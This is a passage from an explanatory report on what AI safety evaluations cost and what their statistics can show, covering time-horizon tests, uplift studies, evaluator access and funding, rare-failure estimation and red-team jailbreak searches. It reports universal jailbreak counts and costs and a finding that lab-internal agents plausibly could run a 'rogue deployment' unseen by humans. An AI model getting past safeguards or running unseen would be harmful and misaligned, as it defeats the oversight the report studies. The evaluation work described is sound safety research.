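| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
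| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Doubling time for models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Doubling the number of long tasks lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 21 hours to 12. But it also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by more than half, though the model hadn't changed, and made progress since 2023 look faster. METR attributes most of the changes to the different tasks and to chance. A tester who pays for new tasks therefore can't just add the results to the old series, and may have to pay to run older models again. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

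On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder suite of test tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR also added more open-ended tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and models still do worse than people on these. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the change, according to Newsroom America. The open-ended tasks leave more room for models to improve, but testers have to pay people to grade them.

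Saturation is a particular problem for release decisions, because developers often justify a release by arguing that the model can't do some dangerous thing. Opus 4.6 saturated the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the ability to automate AI research, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. They said no. Surveying staff is cheap and quick, but outsiders have little reason to trust the results when a company surveys its own.

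Harder cybersecurity tests can require material that testers have to buy. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a "hard mode" of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit zero-days, serious software flaws that nobody has made public. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that to do this responsibly, his team would need to buy information about such flaws. One zero-day can cost 50,000 to 100,000 dollars, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. The 20 needed for a benchmark of that size would cost 1 to 2 million dollars, before the cost of running any models. One AI developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the money but expose other people's systems to the test.

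### Comparing people with and without AI

A human uplift study, which compares people with and without AI, doesn't need a scale of task difficulty. In METR (2025), experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it was making them faster, so a survey of them would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

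METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. These do speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but the study can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks for this kind of reason.

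Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five take 4 hours each and the other five take 9, so the total falls from 100 hours to 65, a saving of 35%. If the developer submits only the second five, the study finds a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer chose the tasks before METR assigned them. Many developers also now run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on one task is a poor measure of how much they get done.

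A tester could pay people more to work without AI, but this might be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of what the company's researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

Recruiting participants is easier if everyone gets AI, with one group using the current model and the other the next one. But such a study measures only what the newer model adds to the current one. If each of five successive models made an attacker slightly more capable, each comparison could look harmless even though the total increase was large.

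Uplift studies are also slow. One study of whether AI helps people with work related to biological weapons took months. By the time a study ends, the developer may have replaced the model, so the result usually comes too late to inform the release decision. METR is looking at faster methods, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release, where they used to get weeks. SecureBio, for example, had four days with OpenAI's Astra. METR's standard time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so it wouldn't fit in that time.

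Access during those days can be poor. Researchers often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits its traffic. A tester who wants to make 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens each in five days would need the model to process about 7 million tokens a minute without a break. Testers who hit the limit have to make fewer or shorter runs, even if the tokens are free.

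Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that test periods are short and access is limited because companies share unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. Earlier access would also give testers more time, but developers would have to share the model while it was still changing.

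Anthropic has gone furthest in formalising access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes its system of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.

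A developer's right to remove information can greatly weaken the evidence in a published report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, concludes that the pace of development had roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and the report states that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the removals especially frustrated critics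 who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

Access can still produce findings that nobody could get from outside. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which the agents would run without any human knowing.

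Employees may also worry about talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to bringing in external assessors.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. In all of 2024, it received 13.6 million dollars in contributions, according to CNBC's account of its tax filing. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Earlier, in October 2024, the research institute RAND (2024) announced that The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, had committed about 38 million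 dollars to a joint programme between RAND and METR.

More money hasn't removed the shortage of people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers. The developers want many of the same people and can pay far more than a charity.

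METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It accepts many free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and other research. The tokens are probably worth less to METR than early access to models. Its 1,000 runs would cost about 10,000 dollars at the 10 dollars that AISI paid for an average hacking run, but METR could not buy access to a model that a developer refused to share.

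Other evaluators take money from the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term governments or a shared fund should pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may stop getting work.

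Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the auditing firm Arthur Andersen as an example of a conflict of interest. It earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards results that suit the client's management. An assessor can also have less obvious reasons to be lenient, such as shares in a former employer or hopes of a job with the company under review. Koivula and Tlaie describe the German inspection associations known as TÜV as a better model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. When many companies share the cost, an inspector can fail one of them without losing most of its income.

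### Testing costs and training costs

In November 2024, Wilson argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that safety tests were too cheap to slow down innovation. She estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4. She called this a back-of-the-napkin estimate and said her argument would hold even if it was off by a significant factor.

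The estimate of 235,000 dollars is now far too low for a thorough set of tests. It would pay for two to four zero-days, or for 29 attempts at a 160-hour task at METR's minimum wage. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 a researcher at the 90th percentile of usage used 23,000 dollars' worth of coding agents a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would spend the full estimate in about ten days.

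Wilson's conclusion still holds for developers. She cited a forecast that training a model would cost 1 billion dollars by 2027. Even if tests had become a hundred times more expensive, they would cost 23.5 million dollars, or about 2.4% of that, so a developer that can afford the training can afford the tests. Delay probably costs developers more than the tests do, because a company that waits a month for results may lose sales if competitors release new models every few weeks. Wilson's comparison with training costs does not include these lost sales.

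But the same 23.5 million dollars is more than METR received in the whole of 2024, and about a third of what it raised in its record six months. Outside evaluators have no billion-dollar product to cover the expense. As tests become more expensive, a growing share of them may therefore come from developers, who have an interest in the result, and from a few well-funded organisations such as AISI and METR. Sharing methods and tools can help. RAND and METR promised to give other researchers those from their joint programme, partly so that newer organisations could start more cheaply. Shared tools save on development, but each evaluator still has to pay its own experts and needs its own access to the models. Testers also can't publish their hardest tasks without risking that developers will train on them.

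### What the rules require

No general US federal law required outside testing as of autumn 2026. At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document at the White House promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and NPR reports that it was a sign that the government would not regulate for now.

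A code of practice that developers can choose to sign accompanies the European Union's AI Act. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the code sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment.

Several US states are moving towards licensing evaluators. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state register of AI auditors. The policy non-profit Fathom originally proposed that a government license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House of Representatives in July, contains a similar provision. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on developers for revenue and begin "rubber-stamping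 stuff" to stay in favour.

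## How many runs does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Whoever pays for an evaluation, the budget limits the number of runs and therefore what the results can establish. A few dozen runs can be enough to distinguish a good agent from a bad one, but showing that an agent almost never does something dangerous can take millions of runs.

### Error bars on a success rate

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and succeeds at 25 of them. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. When each result is either a success or a failure, it is

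> SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 50%, plus or minus 14 points. The agent's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 36% or as high as 64%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. A margin of 7 points requires 200 tasks, and a margin of 1 point requires about 9,600.

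The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

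Agent tests have the same problem when several tasks use the same simulated network or the same piece of software. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, grouping multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 tasks in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3, so the 50 tasks give about as much precision as 17 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 14 points to 24.

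Running each task several times helps up to a point. In Miller's example, tasks range evenly from ones the model always fails to ones it always passes. Four runs per task halve the variance, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of tasks is also a source of error. With 50 such tasks, the margin of error falls from 14 points to 10 with four runs each, and to 8 with unlimited runs. Running 200 different tasks once each would reduce it to 7. Testers often choose repeats anyway because new tasks are expensive to write. Repeats are also the right choice when the claim concerns only those 50 tasks, because they can then remove nearly all of the uncertainty.

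Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. If each model attempts its own 50 tasks and scores about 50%, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 points. Miller recommends giving both models the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin drops to 14 points without any extra runs. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations.

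### What zero failures can show

The standard error is no use when an agent never fails, so testers need a different calculation. With *p* at 0 or 1, the formula gives an error of zero, even though 50 clean runs don't prove that the agent is perfect.

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

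> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

> p ≈ 3 / n

If n runs produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1 in 100. The table shows how much it would cost to demonstrate lower rates at an illustrative 10 dollars a run. The last two columns apply if exactly one run fails, which raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

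| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Cost (dollars) | Runs needed with one failure | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 47,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million | 4.7 million | 47 million |

The 30 million dollars in the bottom row would pay for testing one model for one kind of failure, and it is more than twice what METR received in contributions in 2024.

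To be likely to pass, a system has to be much safer than the limit. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. A tester who sees a failure can't just repeat the test until the system passes, because repetition makes it easier for an unsafe system to pass. A system that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test on a single attempt, but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

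If the grader misses half of the failures, the true bound is 6/n. The result applies to the version tested, so a developer who retrains the model can't assume that the bound still holds.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had a record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

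That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require driving until about 96 deaths had occurred. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need methods besides test-driving to prove their cars safe before release.

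### At least once, or every time

An agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several tries can be far higher than its chance of succeeding every time. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently, then over *k* runs

> chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k
>
> chance of success every time = p^k

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a person gains by repeating a harmful request. They put 313 such requests to five small models, without using any trick to get around the models' training, and compared each model's single most probable reply with 10,000 sampled replies per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged by their most probable replies, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 samples, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to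 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

With so many samples, even a very accurate grader's mistakes could produce much of this effect. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model had never given one. The judge was probably better than that, since it flagged replies to only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. But anyone counting rare failures has to know how often the grader is wrong, even if its errors are as rare as the failures.

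An agent that resists 99.9% of attempts to hijack it has only a 37% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row. Customers also care about consistency, because a company can't put an agent in charge of refunds if it handles the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday.

The standard example is an early result from τ-bench, the test in which a language model plays the customer. Agents completed 60% of tasks on a single run but only 25% when they had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.6^8, or 1.7%. The agents were evidently reliable on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others, which the 60% average does not show.

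Those models are long out of date, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. But in AISI's experiments with large token budgets, newer models solved tasks more consistently on most benchmarks.

Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Even eight runs are too few to show that an agent rarely fails a particular task, since an agent that passes all eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31%. By April 2026 the leaderboard's team had stopped evaluating new models in order to work on reliability.

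### Making rare failures common

Most of the runs in the table above are wasted, in the sense that nothing dangerous comes close to happening. Importance sampling is a way to spend more of them on dangerous situations. The tester makes the situations that lead to failure more frequent, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If *p(x)* is the probability of a run *x* under normal conditions and *q(x)* is its probability in the altered test, then

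> weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x)
>
> estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / n

Suppose that in a driving simulator, another car cuts in front of the tested car in 1 run out of 10,000. The tested car crashes in a tenth of these cut-ins and at no other time, so its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. An ordinary test would need about 10 million runs to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value.

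The tester instead makes the cut-in happen in half of all runs, so 2,000 runs produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. This method gives the same answer with about the same precision, using one five-thousandth of the runs.

The method fails when the tester overlooks one of the ways the system can fail. Suppose that debris also falls from a lorry in 1 run out of 20,000 and always causes a crash, but the tester didn't think of it. The true crash rate is now 6 in 100,000, yet about 95% of the time a test of 2,000 runs will still give an estimate near 1 in 100,000, with a misleadingly narrow error bar. In the other 5%, debris will fall in a run without a cut-in. Such a run has a weight of about 2, so that one crash will push the estimate to around 1 in 1,000. The method is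 unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole test would be correct, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to find the dangerous situations. In a traffic simulator based on recordings of real driving, they trained the network to control the cars around the autonomous vehicle, which drive normally most of the time but occasionally make a hostile manoeuvre with a known probability. They rewarded the network more when its manoeuvres made the final estimate more precise.

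Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic is relevant to a crash. The researchers used a method they call dense learning, which discards every moment when a crash isn't possible in the near term and joins up the moments that remain. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A standard network trained on all the data learned nothing, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes.

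On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 runs in the hostile traffic. The weighted estimate agreed with the crash rate in normal simulated traffic, about 1 in 6.3 million, which the researchers had checked with 234 million ordinary runs. The method needed about 91,000 runs on average to reach a set precision, instead of 190 million ordinary runs. The team also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. These tests needed 156 and 117 runs, while the team estimated that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million.

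Feng and colleagues also saw the failure in practice. When they trained the network in a more usual way, on traffic it was controlling, it caused more and more crashes during training. This looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Weighting also can't correct for hazards that the simulator lacks. This simulator includes other vehicles and the shape of the road but not conditions such as the weather, so its crash rates don't reflect the effects of those conditions.

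#### Rare outputs from language models

Importance sampling suits language models because they assign a probability to every token they write, which makes it easy to calculate how much weight each sample should get. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They sampled from the copy and weighted each reply by how probable it was under the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

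In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went much further and retrained the copy to produce the rare event. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, for which ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to get a standard error of 10%. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient, including the cost of training. But it was much less precise. With 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, which may be good enough to tell 1 in a billion from 1 in a million.

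Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could check, mostly the appearance of a particular token in a passage of up to 50 tokens, and their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters. Agents write far more than 50 tokens, and each run's weight is a product with one factor per token. If every token is 1% more probable under the altered copy, the weight is 0.61 after 50 tokens and about 10^−43 after 10,000. Small differences between runs therefore change the weights so much that a few runs determine the whole estimate. One of Angell and colleagues' techniques limits this by using the unsafe copy only for the start of a reply and the original model for the rest, but it helps only if the failure depends on how the reply begins. Outside testers have a further problem, since they usually can't alter a company's model or see all of its token probabilities.

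Another approach samples only from the original model and copies the attempts that seem most likely to fail. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many half-written replies and group them by how likely each seems to end in failure. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 look risky. The tester makes 500 copies from those 10, gives the copies a combined weight of 1%, and reduces the other 990 replies to 500 with a combined weight of 99%. The model then continues all 1,000 separately. If 50 of the risky copies end in failure and none of the other replies do, the estimated rate is 50/500 of 1%, or 1 in 1,000.

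The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but the method is more efficient only if early signs predict the failure. Using it on agents would require copying the sandbox as well as the text, which is easy for a virtual machine but impossible for a live website. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the related idea of breaking a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, if an event requires three steps, and each has a 1% chance given the steps before it, the event has a 1 in a million chance.

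All of these methods estimate how often a known kind of failure happens. A search for attacks can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer may test only a thousand requests but want to know how bad the worst of a billion will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the riskiest requests in a small sample are often enough to forecast this. They measured the probability that the model would respond to each request in a particular harmful way. These probabilities are useful even if the model never responds that way in the test, because a probability of 1 in 10,000 is a worse sign than 1 in a billion.

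They convert each probability *p* to a score,

> ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores. On a graph of the score against the logarithm of how rare it is among the requests, these ten points tend to lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of 10,000 or 100,000 requests, and reversing the formula turns the score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the request that ranks 1st in 100 has a probability of 10^−6, and the one that ranks 1st in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. Ten times as many requests have reduced the exponent by a third. On this scale a straight line means that the same thing happens at every further tenfold step:

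| Number of requests | Probability of harm from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is a more dangerous error than being too high.

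To save money, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The probability that an agent fails usually can't be computed this way and has to be estimated from repeated runs. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 100,000 runs and cost 1 million dollars at 10 dollars a run, but that would still be too few runs per task to measure probabilities far below 1%.

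The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and the small sample contains the same kinds of request as real use. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when real use differs from the sample, or when attackers adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured how likely real messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic, were to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, with 250 messages in the sample and 2,050 in simulated deployment, it was too low by a factor of about 60. If one kind of message is both rare and unusually dangerous, a small sample will probably contain none of it, and the line will describe only the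 milder messages.

Their remedy is to repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to make the forecast from the sample more accurate. They allow only changes that lower an input's risk, so that the model can't become more predictable by becoming worse. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, and by a median factor of about 3 on the toxic messages. Developers can train this way only on inputs they have already collected, so it offers little protection against kinds of requests nobody has seen.

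### Failures that nobody has listed

The rule of three, importance sampling and forecasting all require testers to define failure in advance, but agents also fail in ways that testers didn't expect. The Good-Turing estimate, a classic statistical method, can estimate the chance that the next run will show a new type of failure. It is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 60 types have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 runs, the chance is about 60/1,000, or 6%.

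Testers usually want to check this figure as they go and stop when it is low enough. That makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, because someone who checks it after every run has many chances to stop after a lucky stretch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

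They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a particular known failure would be enough to show that its chance was below 10%. The numbers differ because these agents failed often and in many ways, so new types kept appearing for thousands of sessions.

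Someone also has to label all those sessions. Li and colleagues found that a cheap automated labeller could reduce the number of careful checks from 3,045 to 896, but its errors increased the number of sessions required from 3,045 to 8,943. At 10 dollars a session, the extra sessions cost about 59,000 dollars, so the labeller saves money only if a careful check costs more than about 27 dollars.

The bound holds for sessions like the ones in the test. Li and colleagues can adjust it when the test differs from real use in a known way, such as when testers deliberately gave the agent more database tasks than customers would, but not for an attacker, who will look for requests that ordinary users never make.

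## What does red-team testing cost, and what does finding nothing prove?

Red-teamers search for failures using requests that ordinary users never make, and they use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. Their success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a system will fail in ordinary use. The rate depends on the testers' skill, their budget and how much of the system they can see.

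OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example in which testers' access probably affected what they found. Four private firms tested the model's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, did find new jailbreaks. They may also have had more computing power, so access might not explain the whole difference.

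Testers are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares them to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model.

### Experts, crowds and automated search

The main cost of an expert team is specialists' time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. At an assumed 150 dollars an hour, six hours of one person's time costs 900 dollars, but this leaves out the years such a team spends learning to attack models. OpenAI prefers to hire the same outside firms for successive launches so that they don't have to start from scratch. For GPT-5.6, four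 firms worked for more than a month.

A public bounty costs the developer little unless somebody succeeds. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one that OpenAI announced in April 2026, which offered 25,000 dollars for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biological safety questions. Participants had three months and could test only the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. If 100 equally skilled people enter and one wins, the average return is 250 dollars, which pays for less than two hours' work at 150 dollars an hour. A bounty of this size may therefore attract many short attempts and few long ones.

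Crowds are valuable because they try things that a small team wouldn't think of. Gray Swan (2026), a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and turns their attacks into benchmarks. But when nobody claims a bounty, the developer can't tell whether skilled people tried and failed or never tried. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, give several reasons skilled people might stay away. Only OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties covering biological and similar weapons. Both require participants to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they grade the submissions themselves using unpublished criteria. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

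Automated search replaces most of the labour with computing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, looking for universal jailbreaks in the model. At an assumed 1.50 dollars an hour, that is about 1 million dollars, or 42 times the bounty. The best jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI's fixes.

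OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra. That figure covers only one part of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that the search took less computing than before.

### FAR.AI's price comparison

Those searches used different methods, so their results can't be used to rank companies' safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit in California, tried the same attacks on leading models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe building the attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak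 if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

Trying every attack on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI instead began with 8 requests per domain, or 240,000 attempts, and continued only with attacks that worked on at least half of those requests. An attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing this first screen, so screening lost very little accuracy.

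| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one by random search (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than 14,200 |

The first two prices are the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The search on Grok therefore cost about $3,700 in total, and the one on Gemini about $5,000. The $14,200 is a statistical estimate, not money FAR.AI spent. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 attacks works, the true success rate is probably no more than 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then have to test at least 333 attacks on average to find one that works, and Timm and colleagues multiply this number by the cost of testing one attack.

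This kind of estimate rises with every failed attack, so it partly reflects the size of the test. Timm and colleagues give the same estimate, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain where they found nothing, including biology on Grok. The estimate is also an average, so some attackers would succeed after spending much less. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed by spending $1,500 or less.

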